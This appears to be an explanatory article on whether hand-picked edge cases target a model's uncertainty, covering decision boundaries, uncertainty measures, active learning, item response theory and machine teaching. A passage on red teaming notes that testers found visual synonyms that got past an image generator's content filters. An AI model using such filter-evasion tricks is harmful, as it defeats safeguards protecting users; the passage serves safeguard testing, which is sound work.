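# Do human-selected edge cases target what a model is uncertain about?

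## What edge cases, decision boundaries and model uncertainty are

People who train AI models, test them or write rules for them often choose difficult inputs by hand. They expect a few hard cases to expose weaknesses, or settle policy questions, that a large random sample would mostly miss. An edge case is an input that someone selects because they expect the right answer to be hard to determine or the model to handle it badly. They usually judge this by what people find difficult. A model's uncertainty is a property of the model that researchers can measure on any input, and it may not be high on the inputs people expect to be difficult.

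Suppose a content moderation team collects twenty posts that it finds borderline under its rules against abuse, then checks the output of its classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier gives several of the twenty a 99% probability of breaking the rules. It gives a probability close to 50% to other posts that nobody on the team thought worth discussing.

Real models can be confident about comments that people disagree on. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 public comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Yadav prints four comments that the model gave a 96% probability of being toxic, while between 30% and 60% of raters called them toxic. Yadav picked the four to illustrate the pattern, so they show that it occurs but not how often a moderation team would choose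 such comments.

### A classifier with one input

A classifier might reduce every post to a single number x for harshness, from 0 to 10, and compute the probability of a violation as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5))). The probability is 0.5 at x = 5, where the more likely answer switches from "allowed" to "violates". This point is the model's decision boundary. (With two input numbers the boundary would be a line, and with thousands it would be a surface with too many dimensions to draw.) If the team's rules forbid only posts with a harshness of 7 or more, the true boundary, which separates the correct answers, is at 7, and the classifier wrongly labels posts between 5 and 7 as violations.

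| Post | Harshness | Probability of "violates" | Confidence | Entropy (bits) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.13 | allowed |
| B | 5.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | allowed |
| C | 6.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.15 | allowed |
| D | 7.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 | violates |

Confidence here is the probability a model gives its preferred answer, as in Singh and Pakrashi's *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026). Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the answers. It is the negative of the sum of each answer's probability multiplied by the logarithm of that probability. With two answers and base-2 logarithms, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely.

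A team working from its rules will pick C and D because both are close to 7. The classifier is confident about both, though it is wrong about C and right about D. Only B is near the classifier's boundary, and the team has no reason to pick it because the rules clearly allow it.

In this example, the cases nearest the boundary also have the highest entropy because there are two answers and the cut-off is 0.5. With four possible answers, probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 put a case right at a boundary with an entropy of 1.14 bits, while 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 make one answer clearly the most likely but give a higher entropy of 1.92 bits. The cut-off also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a toxic comment is five times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, as in one of Yadav's set-ups, the policy with the least expected harm removes any comment whose probability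 of being toxic is above 0.167.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, of all the posts it gives a 90% probability of violating the rules, nine in ten do. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* that modern classifiers are often overconfident. The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. When there are two possible answers, this moves a probability of 99% towards 50% but does not change the decision boundary or the order of cases from most to least certain. The classifier would still be far more certain about C than about B.

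It is also unclear what the probabilities should match when people disagree. In the cyberbullying collection that Bisharat and colleagues studied, five workers graded the severity of each comment. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the 9,553 abusive comments that had a single most common grade. Checking a model against the majority grade treats a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one. Researchers can keep the difference by applying the entropy formula to the votes. Three votes for "moderate" and two for "severe" give 0.97 bits of human disagreement. Yadav compared the moderation model's probabilities with the share of raters who called each comment toxic. When the model gave a probability of 0.97, that share was only 49% on average. A correction curve fitted to those shares turned the model's raw 0.5 into 0.24, which means that about three in four raters did not call the comments at the model's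 boundary toxic.

### Two sources of uncertainty, and two kinds of error

A model can give two posts a score of 50% for different reasons. One post is a sarcastic compliment between strangers. The training data contain thousands of similar posts, and raters split evenly on them. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more data would not reduce it. The other post contains a slur coined last month that does not appear in the training data. A few hundred labels would resolve the uncertainty, so it is epistemic.

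A single model's output of 50% does not distinguish the two, so researchers train several models on the same data and check whether they agree. The entropy of the models' averaged prediction is the sum of two parts. Researchers interpret the first part, the average of the models' separate entropies, as aleatoric uncertainty. They interpret the second, which measures disagreement among the models, as epistemic uncertainty. If two models both give the sarcastic post 0.5, the averaged prediction and each model's prediction all have 1 bit of entropy, so the disagreement is zero. If one model gives the post with the new slur 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, the average is again 0.5, but each model's prediction has only 0.29 bits of entropy, so the remaining 0.71 bits come from disagreement.

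Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, object that this reading counts every disagreement as missing knowledge. Judges in a moderation dispute may understand a comment in the same way and still weigh free expression against harm differently, and no amount of data settles that. A second problem is that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what a model takes as input. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone measures the coin's physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers, where measuring an additional feature can shrink uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. An insult that is ambiguous alone may be clear to a model that also receives the five preceding comments, as the models of Bisharat and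 colleagues do.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that how much uncertainty more data would remove depends on which data someone gathers next, so it is not a fixed property of the case. The paper treats disagreement among models as an estimate of this reduction, and in its simulations the estimate could be far off when the models had little data. It also distinguishes a model's uncertainty from its accuracy and from the spread in the data. People routinely infer one of these from another, but the inference may not hold.

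Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call an error made with low confidence a known unknown and an error made with high confidence an unknown unknown. In the table above, B is a known unknown and C is an unknown unknown. Their example is a classifier for pictures of cats and dogs, trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the classifier may learn only colour, in which case it labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the inputs the model is least certain about for people to label, would not select the white dog.

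Random checks do little better when the important cases are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a filter that keeps advertisements off hateful web pages. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the filter correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of other pages, a reviewer must read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter missed, and will also see about 1,000 false alarms. This is a large part of the reason for asking people to search for failures.

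### Four questions in one

Whether hand-picked cases target a model's uncertainty is really four questions, which studies often run together:

- Is the chosen case near the model's decision boundary?
- Is the model epistemically uncertain there?
- Is the model wrong there?
- Would the case's label teach the model much?

The answers come apart even in very simple examples.

| Case | Near the boundary? | Epistemically uncertain? | Wrong? | Would the label teach much? |
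|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic post; every model gives 50% | yes | no | no settled answer | little |
| Post with a new slur; models give 95% and 5% | yes, on average | yes | one model is | much |
| White dog; the model relies on colour | no | yes, if an equally good model relies on shape | yes | much |
| Post D; just past the true boundary | no | no | no | little |
| A one-off oddity; every model is confidently wrong | no | no | yes | little, and it may do harm |

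The first model is confident but wrong about the white dog. A second model that fits the same photographs by the shape of the nose would label the dog correctly, and the disagreement between the two would reveal epistemic uncertainty despite the first model's confidence. But if every model in the set has learned to classify by colour, they will agree on the wrong label, and the measured uncertainty will be low.

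How much a model learns from a label is a separate matter. Suppose the one-number classifier only has to learn its threshold. Learning that B is allowed rules out thresholds below 5.1, while learning that C is allowed rules out thresholds below 6.9, so here the confident error teaches the classifier far more than the uncertain case. Confident errors are not always more useful, however. Attenberg and colleagues warn that oversampling a model's biggest mistakes can be catastrophic for learning, as when outliers pull a regression line away from the rest of the data, although a family of methods called boosting gains a great deal from giving extra weight to mistakes.

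Human disagreement does not answer any of the four questions. A majority of raters called two of Yadav's four contested comments toxic, but not the other two, so by majority vote the same 96% was right twice and wrong twice. Singh and Pakrashi sort cases by whether people are unanimous and whether a set of models is unanimous. They worry most about cases where only the people disagree, because no rule based on the models' confidence will flag them. Someone who picks a case because colleagues argue over it has to look at the models' outputs to find out whether the models disagree too.

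### Who chooses, and what they can see

Annotators, the people researchers hire to label data, count as choosers when their job is to find or write inputs rather than label a given batch. Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for human judges to rule on each page and could not tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's answer immediately. In the final version, they also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, paying up to 50 cents for a fully confident error. A page that the classifier got right with 60% confidence earned a small bonus. These workers could learn something about the model's confidence, but the bonuses encouraged them to look for confident errors rather than pages near the decision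 boundary.

A red-teamer attacks a model on purpose to find harmful or unintended behaviour. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this with outside experts. The company may ask them to explore freely for new risks or to test a named risk area, and its instructions can cover the model's known limits and existing safeguards. Some red-teamers get a version without safety measures, and others get the finished product. They work through a programming interface, the product itself, or a platform that can display several answers to one prompt side by side. The side-by-side display comes closest to showing uncertainty, since answers that vary a lot suggest a spread-out distribution. Otherwise, red-teamers mostly see whether an attack worked. When they found visual synonyms that got past the filters on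 OpenAI's image generator, they could tell that the filters were wrong, but not whether they had failed narrowly or by a wide margin.

In an account of its external testing, OpenAI writes that red teaming "aims to stress test specific safeguards", which is a different aim from measuring what a model can do. Not every finding immediately counts as an error. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), staff decide after a campaign whether each example falls under an existing policy, whether it violates that policy, or whether they need a new one. If they need a new policy, nobody has yet drawn the true boundary.

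Policy writers draw a decision boundary by describing in words how a model should behave and adding examples where the words leave room for doubt. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on the intended behaviour of its models, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec's examples often use a "hard prompt near an important decision boundary". In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer helps, and the violating one first demands an ethical justification. This boundary divides acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and OpenAI does not describe measuring where a model's own answers switch. Writers learn of problem cases from public feedback and from patterns that staff notice during development and testing.

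OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) covers a model that classifies content according to a written policy the user supplies. According to the guide, policy writers should provide four to six short labelled examples "near the decision boundary" and can run a draft policy through the model to find borderline cases. They can then read the model's labels and, on request, its stated reasons and a one-word confidence rating. For a set of teen-safety policies written for this model, outside organisations including Common Sense Media helped OpenAI refine the edge cases to consider in evaluation. The confidence rating is text that the model generates, and it can differ from the probability the model assigns to its label.

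## How to measure what one example tells a model

Researchers can measure a hand-picked case using the confidence rating the model writes out in words, the model's probabilities, the disagreement among several models, or a comparison of the model's answer with the correct one. These measures can rank the same cases in opposite orders, so a finding that people's cases are "hard for the model" or "informative" means little unless the reader knows which measure the researchers used.

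Three invented cases show the differences. In each, two equally trusted models trained on the same data each estimate the probability that a post breaks a rule.

- Case A: both models give each answer 0.5.
- Case B: one model gives "violates" a probability of 1, and the other gives it 0.
- Case C: both models give 0.99 to the wrong answer.

### Measures that do not need the correct answer

The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, p₁ − p₂. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. Both need only one set of probabilities, here the average of the two models'. In cases A and B, that average gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the margin is 0 and the entropy is 1 bit. Case C has a margin of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.08 bits. Uncertainty sampling would therefore select A and B for labeling and skip C.

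It would also have no reason to prefer B to A, although a label for A might be no better than a coin toss. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, describe toy demonstrations in which selection by entropy alone kept returning to points near the decision boundary or in regions where the labels were noisy. Their alternative is Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It starts from the question of how much a label would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Answering this directly means updating the model for every candidate input and every label it might receive. Houlsby and colleagues showed that the same quantity can be computed from predictions alone:

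BALD = H[E p] − E H[p]

This measure is the disagreement term from the previous section, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the models' average entropy. Case A scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, case B scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and case C scores 0.08 − 0.08 = 0 bits. The label in case B provides one bit because it shows which of the two models is right. Statisticians call this quantity expected information gain, and *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) identifies it with query by committee, an older active learning method.

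BALD needs several models that fit the data about equally well, or a substitute that takes less compute, such as the separate trees of a random forest. It misses any mistake that all of them share, as in case C. It can also give high scores to irrelevant inputs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a model that fits a smooth curve along a line. Someone wants predictions between 0 and 1 but takes measurements at M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the BALD score of those measurements goes to infinity, while the information they give about the curve between 0 and 1 goes to zero. For a moderation team, the equivalent would be labelling posts in a language that none of the platform's users write.

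Their replacement, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), counts only information that improves predictions on inputs the model will face:

EPIG(x) = E[ H[p(y\*|x\*)] − H[p(y\*|x\*, x, y)] ]

x is the candidate input and y is its unknown label, while x\* is a random input the model will handle in the future and y\* is its label. The formula gives the average drop in entropy at x\* after the model learns y. In case B, the two models disagree just as sharply on 2% of the posts the platform receives and agree on the rest. BALD is still 1 bit, but EPIG is only 0.02 bits.

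EPIG needs a sample of likely future inputs, though not their labels. It can also take more computation than BALD because it runs over every sampled future input. If the sample is unrepresentative, the wrong cases may score highest. However, in Bickford Smith and colleagues' image experiments, EPIG still performed strongly when they sampled from the pool of unlabelled images instead. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) lists both BALD and EPIG among the criteria for Bayesian active learning.

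### Measures that need the correct answer

The simplest measure of this kind is the loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For the averaged predictions, the loss is 1 bit in cases A and B and 6.6 bits in case C.

Part of that loss may have nothing to do with the particular post, since some labels are rare and hard to guess. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, correct for this with pointwise V-information (PVI):

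PVI = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Researchers fine-tune one model, g′, on inputs with their labels, and a second, g, on the same labels with the input left blank. PVI is the number of bits by which reading the input improves the prediction of the correct label y. If half of all posts break the rule, g gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Cases A and B then have a PVI of 0, and case C has a PVI of −5.6, which means the prediction would have been better without the post.

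An example with a low PVI for one model may not have a low PVI for another. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that correlations between models' PVI scores were above 0.80 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on a dataset of grammaticality judgements. They also found that some of the lowest-scoring items in both datasets were mislabelled.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to find the important training examples after only a few passes through the data. Their EL2N score is the length of the error vector:

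EL2N = E‖p − y‖₂

Here p is the list of the model's probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. The score was averaged over ten training runs. If the two models in the example stand for two runs, cases A and B both score 0.71. In case B, this is the average of 0 for one model and 1.41 for the other. Case C scores 1.40.

The score approximates the size of the gradient, which determines how far one training step on the example would move the parameters. With the usual loss function, the gradient at the model's output is p − y, so a training step on case C pushes the output only about twice as hard as a step on case A, although C's loss is 6.6 times as large. The combined effect of similar posts also depends on the direction of each push. Pushes add up if C belongs to a systematic mistake, but they cancel if posts like A are truly ambiguous, because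 the next one is as likely to have the opposite label. EL2N does not measure direction, and Paul and colleagues point out that a high-scoring example may contribute little because gradients cancel.

The very highest scores are also suspect. Paul and colleagues trained image classifiers on 40% of a standard photo collection and got the best results when they left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. After they randomised a tenth of the labels, the best results came from leaving out more. Their original paper also recommended scoring examples by gradient size before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, traced that result to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues withdrew it in the corrected version.

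Dataset cartography follows each example through a single training run. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability of the labelled answer after each pass through the data, then take two statistics over the E passes:

mean μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ(y|x)

spread σ = √[ (1/E) Σ (pₑ(y|x) − μ)² ]

An example with a high mean and a low spread counts as easy to learn, and one with a low mean and a low spread counts as hard to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues call high-spread examples "ambiguous", which is confusing here. If the two models in the example were snapshots from one training run, case B would count as ambiguous, with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. Case A, which is ambiguous in the ordinary sense, would not, because its spread would be 0. Case C would be hard to learn, with a mean of 0.01 and a spread of 0.

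Many hard-to-learn examples are labelling mistakes, so when a model looks confidently wrong, the label may well be the error. To measure this, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, and trained a simple detector to recognise the flipped items from their mean alone. They then ran the detector on the original data, and two of them relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged items without seeing the existing labels. They found that 67% of the flagged items were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. On the sentence-pair dataset, the figures were 76% and 4%.

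Influence functions come closest to asking what a label would teach. They estimate how the trained parameters θ would change if one training example counted slightly more:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, y)

The gradient ∇L describes how the example pushes the model's parameters, and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the training loss curves around their current values. Multiplying the result by the gradient on a test input predicts the change in loss on that input. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a sign convention in which a positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction on the test input. Cases A, B and C have no influence scores until someone specifies the models' parameters and a test post.

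Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took influence functions from robust statistics. They note that the theory breaks down on non-convex models such as neural networks, but they still found the approximations useful. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that the standard approximation can be inaccurate when a whole group of examples is removed. This matters for hand-picked cases because a team usually adds them to the training data in batches.

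| Measure | Needs the answer? | Case A | Case B | Case C | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | no | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | A and B |
| Entropy (bits) | no | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | A and B |
| BALD (bits) | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| EPIG (bits) | no | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | B, if the models disagree on future inputs |
| Loss (bits) | yes | 1 | 1 | 6.6 | C |
| PVI (bits; lowest is hardest) | yes | 0 | 0 | −5.6 | C |
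| EL2N | yes | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.40 | C |
| Cartography, mean (lowest is hardest) | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | C |
| Cartography, spread | yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |

None of the measures ranks A above B, and no measure that works without the answer finds C.

### What a person gains by knowing the answer

An algorithm that selects unlabelled inputs has to average over the labels it might receive, weighted by the model's own probabilities, but a person who already knows the answer can consider only the correct label. Suppose case C changes slightly, so that one model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.90. BALD is 0.03 bits, because both models give the wrong answer a high probability. But the second model gives the correct answer ten times as much probability as the first (0.10 against 0.01). Once the correct label arrives, the weight on the second model should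 rise from 50% to 91%, an information gain of 0.56 bits. Someone who knew the answer and could see both models' outputs would know in advance that the gain would be about seventeen times the BALD score.

In the original case C, both models gave the correct label a probability of 0.01, so even knowing that label gives no reason to prefer either model. It shows that both are wrong, and they can improve only through further training.

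### Reading uncertainty from a language model

The measures so far assume that a model gives one probability to each possible answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and builds its answer one token at a time, so researchers have to decide what counts as its uncertainty.

For multiple-choice questions they can use the token probabilities almost directly. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, add together the probabilities of variants such as "A" and "a", rescale the options so that they sum to 1 and compute the entropy. They also try simpler measures, such as 1 minus the probability of the most likely token. For free-text answers of N tokens, a common measure is perplexity:

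perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | preceding text) )

A token-based measure of uncertainty rises when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens w₁ to w_N that it produced. Its weakness is that it also counts uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris" even when it has no uncertainty about the city.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning and then applies the entropy formula to the groups. If six of ten answers mean Paris and four mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits, however the model phrased them. The drawbacks are the extra computation to generate many answers and the need for a reliable way to judge which ones mean the same thing.

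Repeated samples from one model are also a poor substitute for samples from several models. In case A, each model's answers would split about evenly. In case B, each model would repeat its own answer every time, so sampling only one would not show that they disagree. In case C, nearly all the samples would agree on the wrong answer.

Asking the model how sure it is, either as a number or in words, takes the least compute of any method. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 115 phrases such as "toss-up" from psychology research. Each phrase's numerical value is based on 336 human ratings on average. They prompted models to use such phrases, then used these values to convert the phrases to uncertainty scores. They compared the scores with semantic entropy and with predictive entropy, a measure based on token probabilities. The comparison used AUROC,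 the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for a score that carries no information.

The ranking of methods varied by dataset. On science questions answered by GPT-4o, the phrases beat predictive entropy by 4.7 percentage points and semantic entropy by 5.6. They did better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but predictive entropy often did better than they did. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4o's phrases scored below chance, so its wrong answers tended to be worded more confidently than its right ones. Duan and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to differences in what the phrases mean. When models write "possible", they are often much less uncertain than people who use the word. Learning new values for the phrases from each model's right and wrong answers brought the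 method level with those that need many samples, but this requires questions with known answers. Duan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues as evidence that decisive wording often doesn't match a model's internal uncertainty.

Even measures computed from the same token probabilities can disagree. Moore and colleagues tested 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, half of them base models and half the same models after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They used expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

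ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of answers, and |Bₘ| is the number in bin m. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, every model had at least one measure with an error of roughly 0.1 or less. The probability of the preferred option was well calibrated for most models but poorly calibrated for the instruction-tuned LLaMa 2 and Mistral models. Instruction tuning worsened calibration on many of the measures, though a few improved on open-ended questions.

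The AUROC and calibration figures show how well each measure predicts whether answers are correct. A direct comparison of which questions each measure marks as uncertain would be stronger evidence, and the models are small or date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the results are uneven enough that claims about a language model's uncertainty on hand-picked cases should be based on more than one measure.

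### Item response theory

Test designers have long had to decide which questions are worth asking. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, fits a curve to each question (or "item"). In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down θ. It equals the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is aP(1−P) and the variance is P(1−P), which leaves a²P(1−P). For an item with a = 2, the information is 1.0 when P is 0.5, 0.36 when P is 0.9 and 0.04 when P is 0.99. The peak is where the test-taker has an even chance. On four-option questions, where a pure guess succeeds a quarter of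 the time, the peak moves up to a success rate of about 68%.

An even chance of being right is different from an even split in the model's output. A model may give 99% to its preferred answer on every question and still be right on only half the questions at some level of difficulty. Those questions reveal the most about its ability, even though its entropy on each of them is close to zero. The information also goes to the examiner, and nothing in the formula says that training on the item would improve the model. To fit the curves, researchers need an answer key and the responses of many models. (A metric called AdvScore applies the theory to people and models together.)

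Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the theory to look for uninformative and faulty items. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. On 1,685 items (8%), every generative model gave the same answer, so the responses could not separate strong models from weak ones. The shared answer was correct for most of these items, and many were clear-cut safety cases.

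To find faulty items they fitted a four-parameter curve:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c allows for guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. If d is low, even the best models often miss the listed answer, possibly because that answer is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the 874 items that the d = 0 curve fitted better. On those items, stronger models matched the key less often than weaker ones.

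Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. These figures rely on GPT-5.4's judgments, which drew on several strong models' opinions and so are not independent of the strong-model disagreement that the method detects. Counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the answer key reached 91.5% alone, so most of the signal comes from that disagreement.

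RM-Bench tests models that score other models' replies. In its chat category, Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the items designed to be hard, compared with 13% of the normal items and 15% of the easy ones. One common fault was pairing a very short "correct" reply with a detailed reply that contained a planted error. The short reply could contain so little that the flawed one was arguably better.

The method can't distinguish a mislabelled item from a correctly labelled one on which weak models guess at random and strong models converge on the same plausible wrong answer. This limitation matters to anyone looking for unknown unknowns. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high score as a reason for someone to review the item, not to change its label.

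## Where an ideal teacher would place examples, and where people place them

Someone who knows the right answers can choose examples that identify the correct rule directly, while an algorithm that selects unlabelled inputs has to search for that rule step by step. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, measure the difference using a simple rule in which every input above a threshold between 0 and 1 is positive.

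With n random labelled examples, the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive is about 1/n, so getting within 0.001 of the threshold takes about 1,000 examples. A learner that always queries the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range each time, so its error shrinks as 2^(−n) and it needs about ten labels. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one on each side and no more than 0.001 apart. For an error below one in a million, random sampling needs about a million labels, the midpoint learner needs about 20, and the teacher still needs two.

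In the one-number moderation classifier from earlier, suppose the learner knows only that the cut-off for harshness is somewhere between 0 and 10, with every position equally likely, and the correct cut-off is 7. The learner asks about posts at 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.88 and 7.19, halving the remaining range each time. The teacher shows a post at 6.9 labelled "allowed" and one at 7.1 labelled "violates". After the first label, the remaining cut-offs run from 6.9 to 10, so the learner gives the post at 7.1 only a 6% probability of violating the rules and would confidently mislabel it. The teacher's second label rules out 94% of the remaining cut-offs and supplies 4.0 bits of information, compared with 1.7 bits from the first label and exactly 1 bit from each midpoint question.

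An ideal teacher places examples at the true boundary, while an active learner picks them from the middle of the region where it is still uncertain. These two places are far apart at first and meet only when the learner has nearly finished learning. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) likewise describes how an active learner still has to explore the boundary, while a teacher can guide it there.

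The teaching dimension of a rule is the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out every other rule the learner is considering. For a set of rules, it is the number needed for the hardest one. Thresholds on a finite list of inputs have a teaching dimension of 2, because the two inputs on either side of the cut-off are enough to identify it. On a continuous range, no finite set of examples rules out every other threshold, so Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, count the examples needed to get within a chosen error. They also point out that a perfect teacher never needs more examples than an active learner, because the teacher could supply the same inputs the learner would have asked about, with their labels.

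But the best place for an example depends on the learner. Inputs next to the boundary are ideal for a learner that might choose any cut-off consistent with its data. A learner that always puts its cut-off halfway between the nearest "allowed" and "violates" posts would learn a cut-off of exactly 7 from posts at 4 and 10, neither of which is borderline. Zhu and colleagues give the equivalent result for a support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Any two points will teach it the target boundary if that boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle.

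Some learners even need a wrong answer to learn the right rule. Ridge regression fits a line but pulls its slope towards zero. If the true line is y = 2x and the penalty is 1, training on the correct point (1, 2) gives a slope of 1. To get a slope of 2, the teacher has to show the incorrect point (1, 4) instead.

### Finding a region the learner does not know about

A threshold is easy to find by asking for labels because each answer can rule out a large part of the range. The task is harder when inputs are positive only inside one narrow interval between 0 and 1. Until the learner finds a positive input, each negative label rules out little, and the learner has no reason to try one remaining place over another. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show what a person can add. A learner that only asks for labels needs on the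 order of 1/ε of them to learn any such interval with error ε. If a person supplies one positive example from anywhere in the interval, the number falls to the order of log(1/ε), because the learner can then find each end by binary search. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 20 labels instead of about 1,000.

Suh and colleagues used a milder version, in which a robot had to learn that a buyer would accept car prices from $1,260 to $1,360 in a market of $500 to $1,500. The active learner needed 26 questions and used the first 14 to find a single acceptable price. A perfect teacher needs four examples: $1,259, $1,260, $1,360 and $1,361.

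Hate speech rarely appears in random checks, but Beygelzimer and colleagues note that a web search quickly finds examples. Attenberg and Provost had already found in 2010 that such searches helped on real data. To analyse this kind of help, Beygelzimer and colleagues define a search oracle, an idealised person who looks for counterexamples. The oracle receives the set of classifiers that still fit the data and returns a labelled input that they all get wrong, or nothing if no such input exists.

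This is case C from the previous section, the shared confident error that uncertainty sampling skips. The theory therefore implies that people should look for unknown unknowns and leave the uncertain cases to the algorithm.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that an input one classifier gets wrong may lie just beyond the end of a learned interval, in which case correcting the mistake moves the end slightly and reveals nothing else. A mistake shared by every remaining classifier, however, proves that the learner needs a different kind of rule. Their algorithm starts with the rule that everything is negative and moves on to single intervals when it sees a positive example. If the oracle then finds an input that no single interval can fit, the algorithm moves on to pairs of intervals, and so on. For a target made of k intervals, the algorithm needs at most k + log(1/ε) searches and does the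 rest with ordinary label requests.

The oracle is much more reliable than a person because it always finds a shared mistake if there is one, while a moderator who searches all afternoon without success may have missed one. The oracle also has to return the label that the best available classifier would give. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider this reasonable when an editor finds an "unquestionable" example of hate speech that got through the filter. The most useful find is therefore a post that people can label easily but the model gets wrong. A post that the moderation team argues over would be a poor choice because its label is less reliable.

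### When the teacher does not know how the learner works

Teaching dimension assumes that the teacher knows which rules the learner is considering. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) show in *Teaching a black-box learner* how much the choice of examples depends on this knowledge. In a small version of their construction, every input has three features, which are either all positive or all negative, and the label is their shared sign. The inputs are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and their negatives. If the learner uses only the first feature, the boundary cases are (1, 2, 3) and its negative, because their first features are closest to zero. If it uses only the second, the boundary cases are (2, 1, 3) and its negative.

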